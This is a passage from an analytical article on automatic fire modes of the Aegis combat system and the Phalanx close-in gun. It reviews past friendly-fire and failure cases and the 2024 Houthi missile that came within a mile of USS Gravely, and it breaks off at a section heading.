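People ordered the Vincennes shot, so the case hardly shows that requiring an order protects airliners. The better argument for requiring one is that a person can use information that nobody put into the rule. Druggan's example was two aircraft flying close together, well away from any airport, which are probably not airliners. A crew that thought of this pattern beforehand could write a rule for it, but it won't think of every pattern.

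*Incorporating Autonomy into Warfighting*, from the research organization CNA, by contrast describes the danger to bystanders as relatively low when a ship at sea defends itself against missiles and torpedoes. That assessment is reasonable for a destroyer alone in the open ocean, but less reassuring for one escorting a carrier whose jets are coming in to land.

Missiles are also scarce. Calabrese told The War Zone that choosing a weapon means asking whether to use a long-range missile early or wait, and what the ship would have left if it waited. If a rule had the ship fire Standard Missiles in pairs, ten false tracks would use up 20, and the crew can't reload during an attack. Some interceptors also need the ship to illuminate the target with a radar beam at the end of their flight. An Arleigh Burke destroyer has only three illuminators, so a shot at clutter could keep one busy when a real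 missile arrives.

### What waiting for an order costs

Aegis began as a defense against Soviet raids in which many anti-ship missiles would arrive at almost the same time. Its radar can track more than 100 targets, but one person who took nine seconds to approve each engagement would need 15 minutes to approve 100. Work writes that the automatic mode exists for raids large enough to overwhelm the operators.

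The Houthi attacks were smaller. The one on 9 January 2024 involved 18 drones and three missiles. At nine seconds per target, one person would need a little over three minutes to deal with them all. Drones are slow enough that the crew can deal with the missiles first, and several ships and carrier jets shared the targets. One person probably could not have handled that attack, but several people giving separate orders could have.

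The other reason to let Aegis fire without an order for each shot is the speed of the incoming missile. The table below varies that speed but otherwise keeps the assumptions of the earlier cruise missile example, including the six seconds to get a good enough track. It compares a shot that Aegis fires as soon as it has the track with one fired 15 seconds later, after an order.

| Missile speed | Automatic shot meets it at | Ordered shot meets it at | Time to impact if the ordered shot misses |
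|---|---|---|---|
| 306 m/s (subsonic) | 17.2 km | 13.8 km | 45 seconds |
| 680 m/s (about Mach 2) | 11.7 km | 6 km | 9 seconds |
| 1,030 m/s (about Mach 3) | 8.6 km | 1.6 km | less than 2 seconds |

Against the subsonic missile, the ship loses 3.4 km by waiting for the order, but the crew still has time to try again. Against the Mach 3 missile, it loses 7 km and the crew has no realistic second chance. Montgomery is referring to the faster kind when she says it is increasingly dangerous to rely on a person as the backstop for a system that crews don't trust. Her argument is much weaker for a C-802 that the radar detects on time.

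A crew that expects to detect missiles late has even more reason to let Aegis fire by itself. If the radar first picks up the subsonic missile at 8 km, an automatic shot meets it at 4.5 km and an ordered one at 1.2 km. Clutter is one cause of late detection, but it is also a good reason to require an order for each shot.

### False tracks and dropped missiles

Sailors call the long streaks on the radar "leaders". The former destroyer captain worried that watchstanders drop them too routinely, and told Ziezulewicz that their reaction is "well, I hope that's clutter". He was watching the Red Sea campaign from afar, and he didn't describe a case in which a crew had dropped a leader that turned out to be a missile.

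The habit is easy to understand. Suppose a watch team sees 500 leaders for every real missile that looks like one. A watchstander who drops everything that looks like a leader is right 99.8% of the time and gets no warning before dropping a real missile. Telling the team to be more careful may not help much, since examining every leader properly would take time away from real tracks.

Montgomery writes that turbulent air and a cluttered coastline can make a radar register false contacts or miss real ones. The Aegis radar's error rate is classified. An article published by CIMSEC, a maritime security organization, charts the ranges at which the radar began to track targets in 20 Navy live-fire exercises under different conditions. According to the article, sea and air temperature, humidity, wind and the state of the sea strongly influence how radar energy travels. Conditions can even affect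 which missile doctrine a crew should select, so the best choice may change from one day to the next.

Conditions in the Red Sea change within a single day, and Robertson, Carney's captain, said that Aegis could perform differently in the mornings and the evenings (Fabey, *US destroyer commanding officer touts reach-back support for Aegis operations*). His crew sent data ashore in real time, and specialists there helped the sailors adjust the system to the conditions.

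Navy tests in fiscal year 2024 continued to raise concerns about the reliability of the radar's hardware, the stability of its software, and the Aegis displays, according to *Aegis Modernization Program*, an entry in the annual report of the Pentagon's testing office, DOT&E. If a display freezes during an automatic engagement, the person on the loop may be unable to monitor it.

Automatic fire would solve the problem of the dropped missile in one respect, since a rule applies to the 501st streak exactly as it applied to the first. But the same rule might have launched interceptors at many of the 500 false streaks. And if the crew has set the radar to filter out so much clutter that it also discards the missile's echo, Auto-Special can't fire at the missile because Aegis isn't tracking it.

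Semi-auto is a possible compromise. The rule would produce a recommendation, and a watchstander would have to reject it deliberately instead of dropping the track out of habit. This should help if alerts are rare, but with 500 false alerts for every real one, watchstanders would probably learn to reject them just as quickly.

### What is public about the Red Sea settings

Neither the officers who spoke about reaction times, including Robertson, nor those who spoke to Ziezulewicz said which Aegis setting a ship was in or described Aegis launching a missile without an order. Their accounts therefore neither confirm nor rule out automatic missile fire in the Red Sea between 2023 and 2025.

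Some evidence suggests that the ships fired on human orders. In 2019 Montgomery described a person in the loop as standard practice, and in 2021 Druggan said that crews reserved Auto-Special for certain situations. Ziezulewicz described watchstanders approving orders to fire, and the Mason's captain spoke of having seconds to decide.

None of this is conclusive. Montgomery was describing a Navy at peace, and a destroyer off Yemen that expects a raid could well be in one of Druggan's "certain situations". Robertson discussed adjusting Aegis to improve its performance in changing conditions, but did not indicate whether the crew also changed the firing settings. Mason's captain was talking about ballistic missiles, and his ship could have had a different rule for cruise missiles, or a different setting once the carrier's jets had landed.

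A captain's "decision" could mean ordering a shot in manual or semi-auto, approving the last step in auto, or choosing not to veto a shot in Auto-Special. A TAO with delegated authority could also make any of these decisions, and an officer avoiding classified details could describe them all in the same words.

The ships' record doesn't settle the matter either. Bradley Martin, a retired surface warfare officer, told Ziezulewicz that the ships had fought far more engagements in a year than the Navy had in the previous 50 years, and had mostly handled them correctly. Either a careful watch team in semi-auto or a well-written rule in Auto-Special could have produced that record.

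Most of the missiles were probably fired on a person's order, after Aegis had done the tracking and the calculations. I infer this from general practice and from how the officers talked, and it could be wrong for any particular shot. The Navy's analysts may well know the answer, since Carney's crew was sending them data from the system during the fighting.

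## Phalanx: how the gun decides to fire, and four earlier failures

Phalanx can find a target without Aegis because each mount has its own radars and computer. Once a sailor has put it in automatic, it can fire at a missile that everyone in the CIC has dismissed as clutter, or at something the crew would never have chosen to shoot. Between 1987 and 1996, one Phalanx did not fire while two missiles hit its ship, and three other mounts hit two friendly ships and a friendly aircraft.

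### From the search radar to the cease-fire

General Dynamics Ordnance and Tactical Systems, the gun's maker, claims in its sales brochure *Phalanx Close-In Weapon System* (2024) that Phalanx is the only close-in weapon in service that can search, detect, evaluate, track, engage and check for a kill entirely by itself. The claim to be the only one is advertising, but an old U.S. Department of Defense fact sheet lists the same steps and continues through cease-fire.

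The search radar works in the Ku band (12–18 GHz) and has a filter, called moving-target indication, that removes echoes from things that barely move. Such filters rely on the Doppler effect. An object closing at speed $v$ shifts the frequency of its echo by

$$f = \frac{2v}{\lambda}$$

where $\lambda$ is the radar's wavelength, or 2 cm at 15 GHz. A cruise missile at 306 m/s shifts the echo by about 30,600 Hz. Something drifting on a 10 m/s wind shifts it by only 1,000 Hz, so the two should be easy to tell apart.

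The computer then uses the object's speed and course to determine whether it is a threat. Military Machine, a general-interest website, describes the trigger as an object approaching the ship at missile-like speed. At the least, the computer has to check that the object is getting closer, is on a course that leads to the ship and is moving too fast to be a bird or a fishing boat. The exact limits are not public. According to NavWeaps, the gun in automatic mode ranks the first six threats at about 10,000 yards (9.1 km) and engages at 4,000 yards (3.6 km). A missile flying at 306 m/s covers the distance between those two ranges in 18 seconds.

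None of those tests shows whose object it is. A friendly jet flying low and fast toward the ship might pass them all. Newer mounts have infrared and video cameras, so a watchstander can look at the target, but only if there is time and the air is clear enough.

Next, the tracking radar locks on and measures the target's position and speed more precisely. The computer uses these measurements to predict where the bullets and missile will meet. The bullets leave the barrel at 1,113 m/s, according to NavWeaps, and then slow down. Assuming an average speed of 900 m/s, here and in later calculations, they need about 1.7 seconds to reach a missile 1.5 km away, during which the missile moves about 510 m. If the missile is heading straight for the gun, its bearing barely changes and the gun can point almost directly at it. If it is crossing toward another ship, the gun has to aim nearly 19 degrees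 ahead. Phalanx should therefore be much better at defending its own ship than at defending a nearby one.

The gun also corrects its aim as it fires, a feature that the Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance's *MK-15 Phalanx CIWS* lists as "closed-loop spotting". The radar tracks both the target and the outgoing bullets, and the computer measures the gap between them and shifts the barrels to close it. Correcting the aim also takes time. Against a target 1.5 km away, the gun fires about 125 bullets before the first one arrives. The radar may be able to measure the error before then, but most of a very short burst would still be uncorrected.

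Finally, the computer has to decide when to stop firing. It can check whether the target has broken up, slowed sharply or turned away, but a damaged missile may keep coming, and a large piece of wreckage can look like a missile. Stopping too soon may let the missile survive, while stopping too late wastes ammunition and sends more bullets toward whatever lies beyond the target.

### How much the gun can fire, and how far

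At 4,500 rounds a minute, Phalanx fires 75 rounds a second, so a two-second burst uses 150 rounds and a three-second burst uses 225. A full magazine holds 1,550 rounds, enough for ten two-second bursts, or for six three-second bursts with 200 rounds left over. Defense Industry Daily's *Phalanx CIWS* says a full magazine lasts for 21 seconds of continuous fire. These calculations don't include the moment the barrels take to reach full speed.

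The gun can also fire at a slower rate of 3,000 rounds a minute, which was the maximum on early versions. Those versions had smaller magazines that held 989 rounds, according to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Phalanx Close-In Weapons System*, enough for about 20 seconds of fire.

If the gun opened fire on a subsonic missile at 3.6 km and kept firing until the missile was 500 m away, it would fire for ten seconds and use 760 rounds, about half the magazine. Two such missiles would nearly empty it. The designers of an early upgrade evidently worried about this, because they changed the cease-fire rules to make the length of a burst depend on the type of target.

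Published figures for the gun's range differ. The Pentagon fact sheet lists the range as classified. Seaforces Online's *mk-15 ciws* gives an effective range of 3,600 m, while Military Wiki's *Phalanx CIWS* gives the 1.5 km already mentioned and a maximum of 6,000 yards (5.5 km). In the days after the attack on Stark, the Los Angeles Times' *Navy Investigators Focusing on Stark's Failure to Detect Missile* reported that the gun was designed to destroy missiles within about a mile.

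These figures may describe different things. The gun may start shooting at 3.6 km and have its best chance of a kill inside 1.5 km, while its bullets may fly as far as 5.5 km. If so, between 1.5 and 5.5 km the bullets are unlikely to stop a missile but can still hit a ship.

### Stand-by, manual and automatic

The setting determines how much of the sequence the gun may carry out alone. The table combines the settings named in the Stark investigation with what officials said about them at the time. The details may differ on current mounts.

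| Setting | What the gun does | What it needs before it can fire |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-by | Has power but is not ready to engage | Someone has to change the setting |
| Manual | Tracks the target and should sound an alarm | Someone has to order it to fire |
| Automatic | Tracks, judges, fires and stops | Nothing further |

Phalanx has a human in the loop in manual mode, but in automatic mode a human is on the loop at best, able to stop the shooting with a hold-fire control. If a watchstander takes a second to realize that the target is wrong and another to reach the control, the gun will have fired 150 rounds. The control works much better as a precaution, applied when a friendly helicopter is coming in to land.

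In manual mode, the operator must also act quickly. The table below uses the earlier 306 m/s missile, and the delay starts when the missile is 3.6 km away.

| Delay before the order | First bullets meet the missile at | Time left to impact |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.7 km | 8.8 seconds |
| 3 seconds | 2 km | 6.5 seconds |
| 6 seconds | 1.3 km | 4.3 seconds |
| 9 seconds | 630 m | 2.1 seconds |

The quickest decision the officers quoted for ballistic missiles took nine seconds. With an interceptor, a delay that long lets the target get about 2 km closer, but the ship still has other weapons to try. With Phalanx, it uses up nearly the whole engagement. An operator who has followed the missile in from 9 km can be ready to give the order when it comes within range, but must be at the console and paying attention.

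So the crew's main decision comes earlier, when someone puts the gun in automatic, and there may be no missile yet. The captain or the tactical action officer is deciding that, for the next few minutes or hours, the risk of responding too late to a missile outweighs the risk to anything friendly that flies toward the ship. An official confirmed to Navy Times that Phalanx shot down the missile near Gravely, but did not say which mode the gun was in.

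According to NavWeaps, early versions of Phalanx had no connection to a ship's self-defense system, even on Aegis ships. Newer versions can exchange information with the combat system, but the Navy hasn't published how the destroyers off Yemen used the connection. A gun that works alone can still use its own radar to detect a missile that watchstanders have dropped from the Aegis display, but it doesn't receive the label if Aegis has already identified a jet as friendly.

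### One mount, two mounts or SeaRAM

Arleigh Burke destroyers carry one or two Phalanxes. Gravely has one, on top of its rear superstructure, according to The War Zone's *Phalanx CIWS Downs Houthi Missile Dangerously Close To Destroyer*. According to Seaforces Online, a mount can turn 150 degrees to either side, which leaves 60 degrees it cannot cover. The ship's own structure may block more. A ship with one Phalanx may therefore have to turn before the gun can fire.

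Some destroyers, including those based in Spain, have SeaRAM in place of one Phalanx gun. SeaRAM keeps the latest Phalanx's radars, cameras and method of judging threats but replaces the gun with a launcher for 11 Rolling Airframe Missiles, small guided missiles that reach farther than bullets. A Phalanx magazine holds enough rounds for about as many two-second bursts, though one missile may well be more effective than one burst. The crew must still decide when to let the mount fire by itself. A mistaken launch may be worse than a mistaken burst because a guided missile can follow the wrong object, unlike bullets.

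### USS Stark, 1987: nobody had enabled the gun

On the evening of 17 May 1987, during the Iran-Iraq War, an Iraqi Mirage fighter fired two Exocet cruise missiles at the frigate USS Stark, which was on patrol in the central Persian Gulf. Both hit, and 37 sailors died. Rear Admiral Grant Sharp led the formal investigation. The copy released by the U.S. Navy (2018) has the opinions blacked out but includes many of the findings of fact.

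According to the findings, the gun was in stand-by throughout the attack, and nobody switched it even to manual. The petty officer who operated it from the CIC had gone to the toilet at about 8:50 p.m. without telling the TAO. The weapons control officer's post was also vacant. When the TAO finally sent an ensign to take it, the ship's second-in-command was sitting in the chair and had to get up.

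The crew had plenty of warning by Red Sea standards. A radar plane had been tracking the jet for some time, and Stark's watchstanders followed it continuously from 9:01. They expected it to fly past. At 9:03 one of them asked permission to radio a warning, and the TAO told him to wait. The jet turned toward the ship at 9:05, about 60 km away, and nobody in the CIC noticed. It fired its first missile at about 9:07. A lookout saw a bright light and took it for something on the water. At 9:09 he called out an inbound missile. The call reached a phone talker in the CIC but not the TAO, and the missile hit within the minute. It didn't explode, but its burning fuel started a fire. The second missile hit 20 to 30 seconds later and exploded.

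The first hit came about four minutes after the turn and two minutes after the launch. Either interval should have been long enough to change a setting, if someone had been at the console and the TAO had believed the jet might attack.

According to the Los Angeles Times' *No Time to Fire, U.S. Skipper Says*, the captain, Glenn Brindel, told reporters that he normally kept the gun in manual because in automatic it might shoot at low-flying aircraft that were not hostile. He also said there had been no time to switch it to automatic. His worry about aircraft was reasonable, but in manual the gun protects a ship only if someone is ready to give the order to fire.

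His account also doesn't match the investigation, which found that the gun was in stand-by. In the Los Angeles Times' *Stark's Missile System May Have Been Malfunctioning*, unnamed officials were puzzled at the time that the gun hadn't raised an alarm, which they said it should have done even in manual. If the radar doesn't search in stand-by, that would explain why there was no alarm. The sources also differ on the gun's earlier state, since the U.S. Naval Institute says the crew put it in stand-by only at about 9:08.

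Stark might not have survived even with the gun in automatic, for at least two reasons. The ship was heading 300 degrees and the missiles came from about 270, roughly 30 degrees off the port bow. This class of frigate carries its only Phalanx near the stern, and the gun can swing 150 degrees to either side of directly astern. The missiles were therefore at the very edge of its arc, and the superstructure was also in the way. The crew never turned the ship to give its weapons a clear shot.

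The gun was also in poor condition. A badly connected wire had made it intermittently fail one of its tests, and the crew hadn't fired it since 22 March. Its calibration was overdue, partly because the crew wrongly thought they could fire it only in approved gunnery areas. The captain had not reported the fault because his combat systems officer had told him the gun would still work in an emergency mode and the suspect part was on order.

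The Los Angeles Times' *Navy Panel Stresses Safety After Stark Attack* reports that Sharp found serious command deficiencies and concluded that the ship's combat system could have defended it if used properly. That system included missiles, a 76 mm gun and decoys as well as Phalanx, and the crew fired none of them. The captain and the TAO received reprimands and left the Navy.

The crew seems to have settled the matter only loosely beforehand. The TAO and two others on watch thought the ship was in readiness condition III White, while the captain thought it was in III Yellow.

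### Yugiri, 1996: the jet instead of its target

On 4 June 1996, a US Navy A-6 bomber towed a target past the Japanese destroyer Yugiri during a large exercise about 1,500 miles west of Hawaii. The War Zone's *The Last Time A Japanese Warship Shot Down A U.S. Navy Plane* describes the drill, which tested how quickly the ship's crew could respond. They had to identify the jet as it approached from the left, then find the target behind it and fire live ammunition at the target. Instead the gun hit the jet, which caught fire and began to spin. Both aviators ejected, and a boat from Yugiri picked them up within minutes.

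The Japanese Defense Agency's investigation found that the gunnery officer gave the order to fire before anyone had contacted the jet to confirm its position, according to The Virginian-Pilot's *Human Error Cited in Downing of Navy Plane by Japanese* (1996). The investigators also faulted the captain for missing the mistake. A Japanese navy official had at first suspected a mechanical problem, according to the same newspaper's *Japan Accidentally Downs U.S. Fighter* (1996). The newspaper's summary of the investigation doesn't include which setting the gun was in.

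The gun's own tests could hardly have prevented it. The jet was at about 210 m and 340 knots (175 m/s), towing the target behind it on a cable. The two therefore had the same speed, nearly the same course and the same Doppler shift, so the only useful difference between them was position.

The size of the difference depends on the length of the cable, and accounts of that length vary widely. US officials put the target about 2.5 miles (4 km) behind the jet, while a Japanese defense official said 100 m. The Aviation Safety Network's *ASN Wikibase Occurrence # 57173*, an unofficial record, gives 5.5 to 6 km.

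With 4 km of cable, the target would have reached any point 23 seconds after the jet. If the gun fired when the jet was 3.6 km away or closer, the target could still have been more than 7 km from the ship, with only the jet in range. An officer who ordered fire at that moment would have given the order too early. With 100 m of cable, the jet and the target would have been in range together, about half a second apart. Even a correctly timed order would then have depended on the radar locking on to the target rather than the jet. The investigators' finding about the jet's position fits the long cable better, though it doesn't rule out the short one.

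Phalanx has since gained cameras, which might have helped here because the weather was clear and a twin-engine bomber looks quite different from a two-meter target. But the officer would still have had to wait for someone to check the picture.

### USS Jarrett, 1991: chaff, with a battleship beyond it

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, the battleship USS Missouri was shelling Iraqi positions with the frigate USS Jarrett nearby. Missouri fired chaff, a cloud of reflective strips meant to draw a radar-guided missile away from a ship. Jarrett's Phalanx, which was in automatic mode, fired a burst at the chaff and hit Missouri.

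Missouri's former executive officer estimated that four rounds struck the ship, according to the U.S. Department of Defense's *TAB H -- Friendly-fire Incidents*. One went through thin metal into a guest cabin. The others bounced off, and nobody was hurt. Jarrett was two to three miles away, too far for the bullets to be expected to stop a missile but well within the distance they can fly.

The Pentagon places the burst during an attack in which the British destroyer HMS Gloucester shot down an Iraqi Silkworm missile. The War Zone's *Battleship Missouri's Sailors Brace For Incoming Missiles In Intense Desert Storm Video* places it later that afternoon, after Gloucester had left and another British ship had seen smoke from a burning oil well and warned that a missile was probably on its way. If The War Zone is right, the gun may have fired when there was no missile in the air.

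It is also unclear why the gun targeted the chaff. The Pentagon says only that it malfunctioned "for some reason". Chaff drifts with the wind, so a working filter and a sensible speed test should reject it. A fault could have defeated them, or the gun may have worked as built, without malfunctioning, and the large, sudden echo got past the tests.

The Pentagon account comes from a study of soldiers' exposure to depleted uranium, a metal used in some ammunition, not from an inquiry into the gun. It blames no one and doesn't identify who on Jarrett set the gun to automatic or when. Whoever did it had a good reason, because there were Iraqi missile launchers ashore, and probably did it well before Missouri's crew fired the chaff.

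### USS El Paso, 1989: a ship behind the target

Only one of the three mistaken shootings killed anyone, and it has the least detailed public account. In October 1989, the amphibious ships USS El Paso and USS Iwo Jima were in a gunnery exercise about 80 miles southeast of Norfolk, Virginia. Fire from El Paso's Phalanx struck Iwo Jima, killing the ship's navigator and injuring another sailor. The Navy initially described what hit the sailors only as shrapnel or projectiles.

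In the usual account, El Paso's gun hit a target drone and then fired at it again as it fell, with Iwo Jima behind it. If so, the gun had the right target throughout. But the Navy's findings, if it released any, are hard to obtain, and this account is much weaker evidence than the Stark investigation. It is not publicly known who had enabled the gun or in which setting.

The geometry makes the story believable. Suppose a drone is 200 m above the sea and 1.5 km from the gun, with another ship 3 km away in the same direction. Ignoring the bullets' drop and the gun's own height, a shot at the drone is 400 m above the sea when it reaches the ship. Once the drone has fallen to 15 m, the shot is only 30 m above the sea at that distance, about the height of a large ship's superstructure. A gun that keeps following the falling drone therefore brings its fire down onto the ship, and nothing about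 the drone's speed or course would cause it to stop.

Against a sea-skimming missile, the gun has to fire almost flat from the start, so any ship within about 5 km on that bearing is at risk. If the destroyer is escorting merchant ships, that could easily be one of them.

### Which safeguard would have helped

| Gun | Who enabled it | What it fired at | Kind of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stark | Nobody | Nothing | Gun not enabled |
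| Yugiri | The gunnery officer ordered fire | The towing jet | Wrong object |
| Jarrett | The crew had it in automatic; who chose this is not public | Chaff | Wrong object, with a ship beyond it |
| El Paso | Not public | A falling drone, in the usual retelling | Right object, with a ship beyond it |

The four cases show that a remedy for one failure can be useless or harmful in another. They can't show how often Phalanx fails, because a gun that spends a month in automatic without firing on any passing helicopter doesn't make the news.

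Stark's gun would at least have had a chance against the missiles if it had been in automatic, but Jarrett's gun was in automatic when it hit Missouri. Requiring an order for each shot would probably have spared Missouri, since a watchstander could have known that the battleship had just fired chaff. That requirement didn't protect the A-6, because an officer gave the order to fire. A camera might have saved the jet, but it would have been little help to Iwo Jima if the gun really was aimed at the drone.

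The better safeguard for the two ships hit by stray rounds would have been to stop the gun from firing in their direction. With one friendly ship nearby, this blocks little of the gun's coverage. A 200 m ship seen side-on from 3 km takes up just under 4 degrees of the horizon, so a no-fire sector with a 5-degree margin on each side is about 14 degrees wide. But the crew has to move the sector whenever either ship moves, and the gun won't fire at a missile that comes in over the friendly ship.

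## USS Gravely, 30 January 2024: the missile that came within a mile

Unlike the Phalanx on Stark, which never had a chance to fire, the one on USS Gravely shot down a Houthi cruise missile close to the ship on the night of 30 January 2024. Anonymous US officials confirmed the close-range shootdown within about a day, but didn't explain how the missile had got past the destroyer's other weapons or say whether a person had ordered the gun to fire.

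### How the story came out

US Central Command (CENTCOM), the headquarters for American forces in the Middle East, announced the engagement in three sentences. CENTCOM (2024) reported that the Houthis had fired one anti-ship cruise missile from Yemen "toward the Red Sea" at about 11:30 p.m. Sanaa time, that Gravely had shot it down, and that there were no injuries or damage. It did not specify a weapon, distance or target.

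*USS Gravely shoots down another Houthi missile over the Red Sea* (Ziezulewicz, 2024) reported the incident the next day as one more intercept among dozens, with nothing to suggest a close call. Much of the short article was about attacks on US troops in Jordan, Iraq and Syria.

CNN's *US warship had close call with Houthi missile in Red Sea* (2024) cited four US officials who said the missile had come within a mile of Gravely, closer than any earlier Houthi attack had come to a US warship. Destroyers had made their previous intercepts at eight miles or more. Gravely used her Phalanx, the first US ship to do so since the intercepts began in late 2023. When the reporter Jared Szuba asked a military official how close the missile had come, the official replied "stupid close", according to a post reproduced in The Atlas News (2024).

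A senior defense official then confirmed the gun and the distance to Navy Times, but declined to say why the crew had used it. The official said the attack did not show any advance in Houthi sophistication, and an official had told CNN the same. These two officials may be the same person, and the Navy Times source may also have been one of CNN's four, so there could be fewer independent sources than the number of articles suggests. Another official refused to discuss the shootdown with The War Zone, citing operational security.

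The details about the gun and the missile's distance therefore come from anonymous sources. They are still fairly safe to believe, because the sources agree and had no obvious reason to invent an embarrassing near miss.

### Where the accounts disagree

Navy Times gives both Monday and Tuesday as the day of the attack. "Monday" must be a mistake, because 30 January was a Tuesday and 11:30 p.m. in Sanaa was 3:30 p.m. the same day in Washington.

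Officials cited by CNN said the missile came within a mile of the ship, while Navy Times reported a nautical mile. The Maritime Executive's *Houthi Missile Got Within a Mile of a U.S. Navy Destroyer* (2024) attributes the nautical mile to CNN's officials, but Tollast converts their figure to 1.6 km, which is an ordinary mile. The two units differ by 243 m, which a missile flying at 306 m/s covers in 0.8 seconds. The word "within" adds more uncertainty because it gives only an upper limit, and a missile destroyed 700 m from the ship would also have come within a mile.

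CENTCOM reported one missile, but the Houthis claimed to have fired "several" at Gravely, according to AFP's *Yemen's Houthis fire missiles at US warship* (2024). The Houthis had an obvious motive to exaggerate. Some missiles could also have crashed early without CENTCOM mentioning them, but it did sometimes report misses. Six days earlier, in *Houthis Attack Commercial Shipping Vessel with Anti-Ship Missiles* (2024), CENTCOM counted a ballistic missile that had fallen into the sea.

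It is less clear whether Gravely was the target. For 30 January, CENTCOM mentioned only the Red Sea, though it was more specific about other attacks. The same January release names the container ship Maersk Detroit as a target, and an April release from CENTCOM (2024) describes a missile and two drones launched "towards USS Gravely". A Stars and Stripes summary on the Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance website says the missile was targeting the destroyer. But *Danger for Sailors Grows as Houthi Missile Gets Within 1 Mile*, a Military.com report, notes that officials had been giving vague and sometimes conflicting answers on this subject for months. Early that January, Vice Admiral Cooper had said there was no specific information that the Houthis had directly targeted any US ship.

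The missile was probably heading for Gravely, given how close it came and what the Houthis claimed. But it could have been flying toward a nearby merchant ship, with a mile as its closest approach to the destroyer. That would make the episode less dangerous and affect the explanation of how the gun came to fire.

### How near the ship came to being hit

Carl Schuster, a retired US Navy captain, gave CNN the most detailed estimate. He put the missile's speed at about 600 mph (268 m/s) and thought it was likely about four seconds from the ship when a two- to three-second burst destroyed it, according to Lendon in *A Houthi missile was just seconds from hitting a US warship*. At that speed, a missile travels a mile in six seconds and about 1.1 km in four. These figures are consistent if the gun opened fire when the missile was a mile away and destroyed it two seconds later. Schuster made his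 estimate as an outsider and didn't claim to have data from the ship.

Debris from a missile destroyed near a ship can still damage it. Schuster said large chunks can fly up to 500 m, and that from about 200 m they can go through the unarmored parts of a ship. He estimated that about 2% of the debris from a subsonic missile like this one might reach the ship, against up to 70% for a supersonic or ballistic missile. At around a mile, debris was a minor danger compared with the risk that the burst would miss, because four seconds leaves time for perhaps one more.

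### From eight miles to one

A cruise missile at 306 m/s takes about 42 seconds to fly from eight nautical miles to one. Interceptors had been stopping Houthi missiles before they came within eight nautical miles, but on 30 January one came within a mile. The public explanations fall into four groups: the ship detected the missile late, interceptors missed it, a fault or a wrong label kept the crew from firing at it, or the crew chose to wait.

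A large raid would have been a fifth possible explanation, since a crew with many targets might not get to the last one in time, but CENTCOM counted only one missile. Jan van Tol, a retired Navy warship captain at the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments, a Washington think tank, also told Navy Times that the Houthi weapons so far didn't appear to be very high-performance. The outer layers of defense should handle a single ordinary cruise missile.

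### Late detection

Van Tol suggested that the missile's flight path may have played a part, because a ship may not detect a low-flying missile until it is well inside the maximum range of the Standard Missiles. That is correct, but it applies to every sea-skimming missile, and a ship can detect one well inside 167 km and still have time to shoot it down at eight miles.

The table below shows how late the detection would have to be. It uses the same assumptions as the earlier worked example, including a radar 15 m above the water and 16 seconds for everything before the launch.

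| Radar first detects the missile at | What could explain that distance | Interceptor meets it at |
|---|---|---|
| 25 km | The horizon, for a missile 5 m above the water | 14.8 km |
| 22 km | The horizon, for a missile at 2 m | 12.4 km |
| 16 km | The horizon, for a missile touching the waves | 8.1 km |
| 12 km | Not the horizon alone | 5.2 km |
| 8 km | Not the horizon alone | 2.3 km |
| 7.4 km | Not the horizon alone | 1.8 km (one nautical mile) |

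In ordinary air, the curve of the Earth can't hide a missile inside 16 km from a radar at this height. The ship would have to rely on Phalanx only if it had no usable track until the missile was seven or eight kilometers away. By then even a missile at wave height would have been above the horizon for nearly half a minute. Low flight could explain part of the lost warning time, but the rest must have had another cause: sand or clutter, unusual air that bent the radar's beam away, badly matched radar settings, or watchstanders who dismissed the echo as false.

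Naval News' *Close Call in the Red Sea*, an opinion piece that calls its own analysis speculative, considers a radar miss unlikely because Gravely had already engaged about 10 missiles and drones successfully and other sensors in the area were constantly supplying data. It also doubts inattention, because crews in such a dangerous area are alert and the ship's automatic warnings make up for some fatigue. These arguments show that such failures should be rare, but they don't rule one out on the one night when a missile got through.

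Tom Karako, who directs the Missile Defense Project at CSIS, told CNN that the Red Sea's narrow waters compress a commander's decision time. This matters less for a sea-skimming missile, because the ship's own radar can't detect one beyond about 25 km. The radar gives the same warning whether the launcher is 60 km or 200 km away. A launcher within 25 km would reduce that warning, and a short flight also gives radar planes and other ships less time to help. Gravely's position that night isn't public.

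The ship's radar recordings would be the strongest evidence for late detection, because they would show when the radar received its first echo from the missile and when Aegis first classed the track as good enough to shoot at. The Navy hasn't released them. *Danger for Sailors Grows* lists late detection as one possibility but gives no evidence that it occurred.

### Interceptors that missed

None of the officials said that Gravely had launched any interceptor missiles. CNN's article describes the general purpose of the Phalanx gun as one of the final lines of defense, for use when other layers have failed. Readers could easily take this to mean that Gravely had launched interceptors and missed, and The Atlas News took the shootdown as "suggesting a potential failure of shipboard interceptor missiles".

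According to Navy Times, it was unclear whether Gravely was carrying Evolved Sea Sparrows. Van Tol suggested that the crew may have tried the five-inch gun without success, but nobody has reported that it fired.

A single miss would not normally have let the missile get so close. In the earlier example, a crew whose first interceptor missed at eight nautical miles could still meet the missile with a second at 9.8 km and, after another five-second delay, a third at 6.1 km. If each interceptor had a 70% chance of hitting, the figure in Bath's illustration, all three would miss less than 3% of the time. The real chance of three misses could be much higher, because if the radar tracked the missile poorly close to the waves, every shot would be less likely to hit.

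A missed interceptor explains the outcome more easily if it was also launched late. An interceptor launched when the missile was 6.8 km away would meet it at 5 km. If that interceptor missed and the crew again needed five seconds, the next one would meet the missile at about 2.6 km, not far outside Phalanx's range.

Launch records or sailors' memories would settle this quickly, since the crew would be likely to notice a missile leaving the vertical launchers. The War Zone thought that Gravely had probably used decoys and jamming as well, but it inferred that from the kind of engagement. A decoy could have made a missile heading straight for the ship pass close by instead.

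### A fault or a wrong label

Naval News also discusses a possible fault in the launchers or firing systems, but says backup equipment makes one less likely. Gravely's other engagements fit that view. Six days earlier she had shot down two of the three ballistic missiles that CENTCOM said the Houthis had fired toward Maersk Detroit. In April she and other US forces destroyed a ballistic missile and two drones. A fault would therefore have had to appear after 24 January and be something the crew could repair or work around.

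However, the January success is weaker evidence than it looks. A ballistic missile descends from high above the clutter at sea level, so a radar problem that affected only low targets might not have shown up.

If Aegis or a watchstander had marked the track as friendly, the crew might have watched the missile come in without preparing a shot, even with working equipment, a good radar picture and a full magazine. The key that disables the vertical launchers could also have been off, but it would have had to stay off for nearly a minute after the crew was otherwise ready to fire.

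A maintenance log could confirm a fault, and the track's label history could confirm a misidentification, but neither record is public. No official mentioned either problem. However, the official who spoke to Navy Times refused to discuss causes at all, so the lack of any mention isn't evidence against either explanation.

### A decision to wait

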